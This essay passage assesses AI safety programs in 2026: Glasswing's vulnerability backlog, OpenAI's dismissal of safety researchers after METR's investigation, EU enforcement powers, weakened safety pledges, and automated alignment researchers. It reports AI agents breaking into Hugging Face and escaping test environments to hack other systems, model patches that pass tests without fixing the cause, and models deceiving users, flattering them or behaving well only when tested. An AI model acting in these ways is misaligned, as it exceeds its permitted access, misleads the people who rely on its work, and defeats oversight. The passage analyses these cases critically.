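Birmingham's schools had broken XO laptops and nobody assigned to repair them. An AI safety program has the same trouble if its tools find problems faster than anyone with the duty, money and staff can fix them, which would show up as a growing backlog.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The project is meant to let defenders find flaws before attackers with similar models exploit them. This would limit the harm AI models could do, but it would not make the models themselves safer. The plan only works if somebody fixes the flaws. Companies employ people to fix their own software, but open-source software often depends on a few volunteer maintainers.

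Anthropic publishes a running total of the security flaws its models have found and a ledger that lists some of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the figures for 2 November 2026, which Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck analysed.

| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings, including those not in the ledger | 37,966 |
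| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates of other findings | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked fixed | 217 |

Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, the ledger contains 5,276 flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 more fixes.

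These figures are a little unfair to Glasswing, because 4,613 of the ledger's entries were less than about two months old, which gave maintainers little time to deal with them. But the ledger already had 2,736 entries in September. Even if all the recorded fixes were for those entries, maintainers had fixed only about 8 percent of them by November. Some maintainers may also have fixed flaws without Anthropic recording it.

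A larger gap in the evidence is that the ledger covers only the flaws Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. He also thinks part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's numbers. Glasswing may therefore be working well for companies with security teams and badly for volunteers, as Toyama's theory of amplification would predict. However, nobody outside those companies can check whether it is working well for them.

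Anthropic recognised part of the problem. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but that its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the models found nothing new. The company responded by offering a free scanner that open-source projects can ask to use. Maintainers who sign up sort the real flaws from the false alarms themselves. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once.

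This shifts work from Anthropic's reviewers to people who may have even less time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had gone through 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as real but of low severity. The scanner is also voluntary, so a project whose only maintainer has lost interest is unlikely to ask for it, though its flaws may be just as dangerous.

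Money could help. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it offered participants up to $100 million in credits for its models and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source security. Credits can pay for writing fixes as well as finding flaws, so the two sums don't show exactly how much went to each task. But reviewing a fix takes a person's time, and credits don't give volunteers an income.

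If AI models could reliably fix the flaws they find, the shortage of maintainers would matter much less. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested models' repairs at the software company 1Password. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws that researchers had recently found in real software, and varied the instructions, the tools and the accuracy of the information they supplied. A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved.

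Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that models can still help, but need close supervision by engineers who know the program. Six difficult flaws are not a fair sample of all flaws, and later models may do better. With the models tested, though, an automatic repair service would have needed such engineers, whom open-source projects lack.

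### Who can act on a warning

Someone must also have the authority to act on a fault in an AI model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

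OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason for the dismissals. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

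Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed him, Korbak and Wang for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three say they had followed the working norms of the time. They argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get someone dismissed, nobody at OpenAI knows what is allowed. They also say that clear procedures for working with outside experts are themselves a safety mechanism.

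The dispute is partly about whether the rules were clear, so the text of the policy and a record of what each researcher shared would do much to settle it. Without them, neither account is clearly better. It is possible both that OpenAI had good reason to protect its information and that the researchers had good reason to think sharing it was part of their work.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the case shows that oversight of OpenAI depended on the company's consent. METR could investigate because OpenAI let it in, and it relied on OpenAI's employees for information. It had no legal power to demand documents or order changes. If other employees now hesitate to answer an outside evaluator's questions, as Korbak and colleagues fear, the next investigation will produce less information, and METR has no way to make up for the loss. OpenAI still had more oversight than many firms. It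 admitted an independent investigator, METR published its findings, and the company has several committees responsible for safety.

The European Commission does not need that consent. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also fine a provider 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission is now the clearest recent example of an institution that AI safety had been missing, an inspector that can fine companies for ignoring the faults it finds.

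The Commission will need skilled staff to use its powers, and it is unclear how far those powers reach. According to Bloomberg, the Commission planned in early December 2026 to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can inspect finished models but not the tests in which these incidents happened. A completed evaluation that forced a company to change its model would be much better evidence that these powers work than the law alone.

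### Pledges that changed

A redefined goal is harder to spot in AI safety than in OLPC, because few safety programs promise anything as easy to count as laptops. The sign is that a program replaces a pledge containing a number, date or firm condition with a vaguer one. The same three questions help to tell an evasion from an honest revision: whether the leaders announced the change, whether they made it before they knew the results, and whether they could fail to meet the new goal.

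OpenAI made an unusually precise pledge in July 2023. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It also promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run many copies of it.

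Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing several unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the new total.

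OpenAI confirmed the change when reporters asked, and said it was spreading the team's members across its other research to help meet its safety goals. It did not say whether the four-year aim or the promise of computing power still stood, which was a poor way to announce a change. It also set no new date or budget, so no one could tell what would count as missing the new goal. But unlike OLPC's Rodrigo Arboleda, who declared success in 2014, OpenAI did not claim to have solved the problem. "Abandoned" describes the Superalignment goal better than "redefined". The original four years run until July 2027, and people can still ask then how much of the problem OpenAI has solved.

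Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more openly. The first version, in September 2023, sorted models by level of danger and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. A second version in October 2024 redefined the levels and gave the company more freedom in how it met their requirements.

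In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed that level's security requirement so that it no longer covered model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change, and a new requirement can be more realistic than the old one. But the timing counts against the change, because Anthropic already knew which safeguards it had and which it would soon need. Anthropic could still fail the narrower requirement. A break-in by outside criminals, for example, would have shown that its security was too weak.

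The third version, in February 2026, went further and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic said that one company might be unable to achieve the more demanding safeguards alone, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and to grade its own progress towards those goals.

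Anthropic plainly announced this change and gave reasons, so the change passes the first of the three tests. Whether it passes the second is less clear. No model had yet forced Anthropic to pause, but the company could see that one might, and a promise to stop means little if the company withdraws it when stopping becomes likely. Competitors were already racing ahead in 2023, so Anthropic could have foreseen that objection. It could less easily have foreseen what governments would do, so the revision may partly reflect something the company had learned.

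Some of Anthropic's new goals are easier to miss than others. It could publish a report after its deadline or leave a roadmap item unfinished. Its remaining promise to delay development is much harder to break, because the promise applies only if Anthropic's leaders judge that the company is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. People who disagree about whether Anthropic is in the lead will also disagree about whether it has kept this promise.

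The policy still involves judgements that could go against the company. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted that the tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability. Thresholds like these are useful only if the tests show in time that a model has crossed them.

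Anthropic's interpretability team changed its plans for a different reason. For years its main ambition was to explain how neural networks work. In April 2025 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic wanted interpretability methods to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would move away from seeking complete explanations of networks and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

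Lindsey presented this as a change and gave the team's reasons. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text was working better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models in use. Lindsey did not claim that the new tools had achieved what the old plan promised, and he said they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

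The team changed course after seeing results, but it deserves credit for reporting the disappointing result along with the change. It also kept much of the original purpose. Amodei wanted to detect problems, and a tool that translates internal activity may do that without explaining the whole model. The words "pay off" are a risk because almost any useful finding could satisfy them. The team could avoid this by stating now what share of known problems its monitors should detect by mid-2028, and how many false alarms would be too many. Amodei's target for 2027 remains a separate test.

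### Measured gains on small models

Some safety programs report results that could have come out badly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and succeeded with all ten. Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

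This is roughly the kind of system the Superalignment team had set out to build, though for a much narrower job. Chen and colleagues did not need to change the goal to report a success. If the agents had failed, the models would have kept deceiving people about as often as before, and if the agents had been mediocre, the human researchers' ideas would have worked better than theirs.

It is less clear how widely the gains apply, because the agents worked on failures that people already knew how to measure. An AI researcher can try many ideas on such failures and use the score to see which ones help, but it has no score to improve when nobody can measure the danger. The most worrying failures may be of this kind, such as a model that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity to do harm.

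A method that stops a small model from flattering people may not work on a large one, which has learned many more ways of pleasing them. A large model may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well only during it. In either case the developer would see a good score and could wrongly conclude that the method had worked. Small models are still a sensible place to start, because experiments on them are cheap and a bad idea does little damage.

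Some of the best methods may also have looked good by luck, as can happen when researchers pick the best of many results. The chosen methods therefore need testing on questions that were not used to choose them.

Mindspark's makers moved from a small trial to ordinary schools. Researchers could similarly apply the agents' methods, unchanged, to a much larger model. They would publish in advance the smallest reduction in deception or flattery they would count as a success, and check that the model had not become less useful.

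They would then need to test it where people use it, including in long conversations, in Spanish and through other companies' apps. A bank that uses the model to advise customers could give a random half of them the version with the new safeguard. After a few months, it could compare how often each version agreed with customers' bad ideas.
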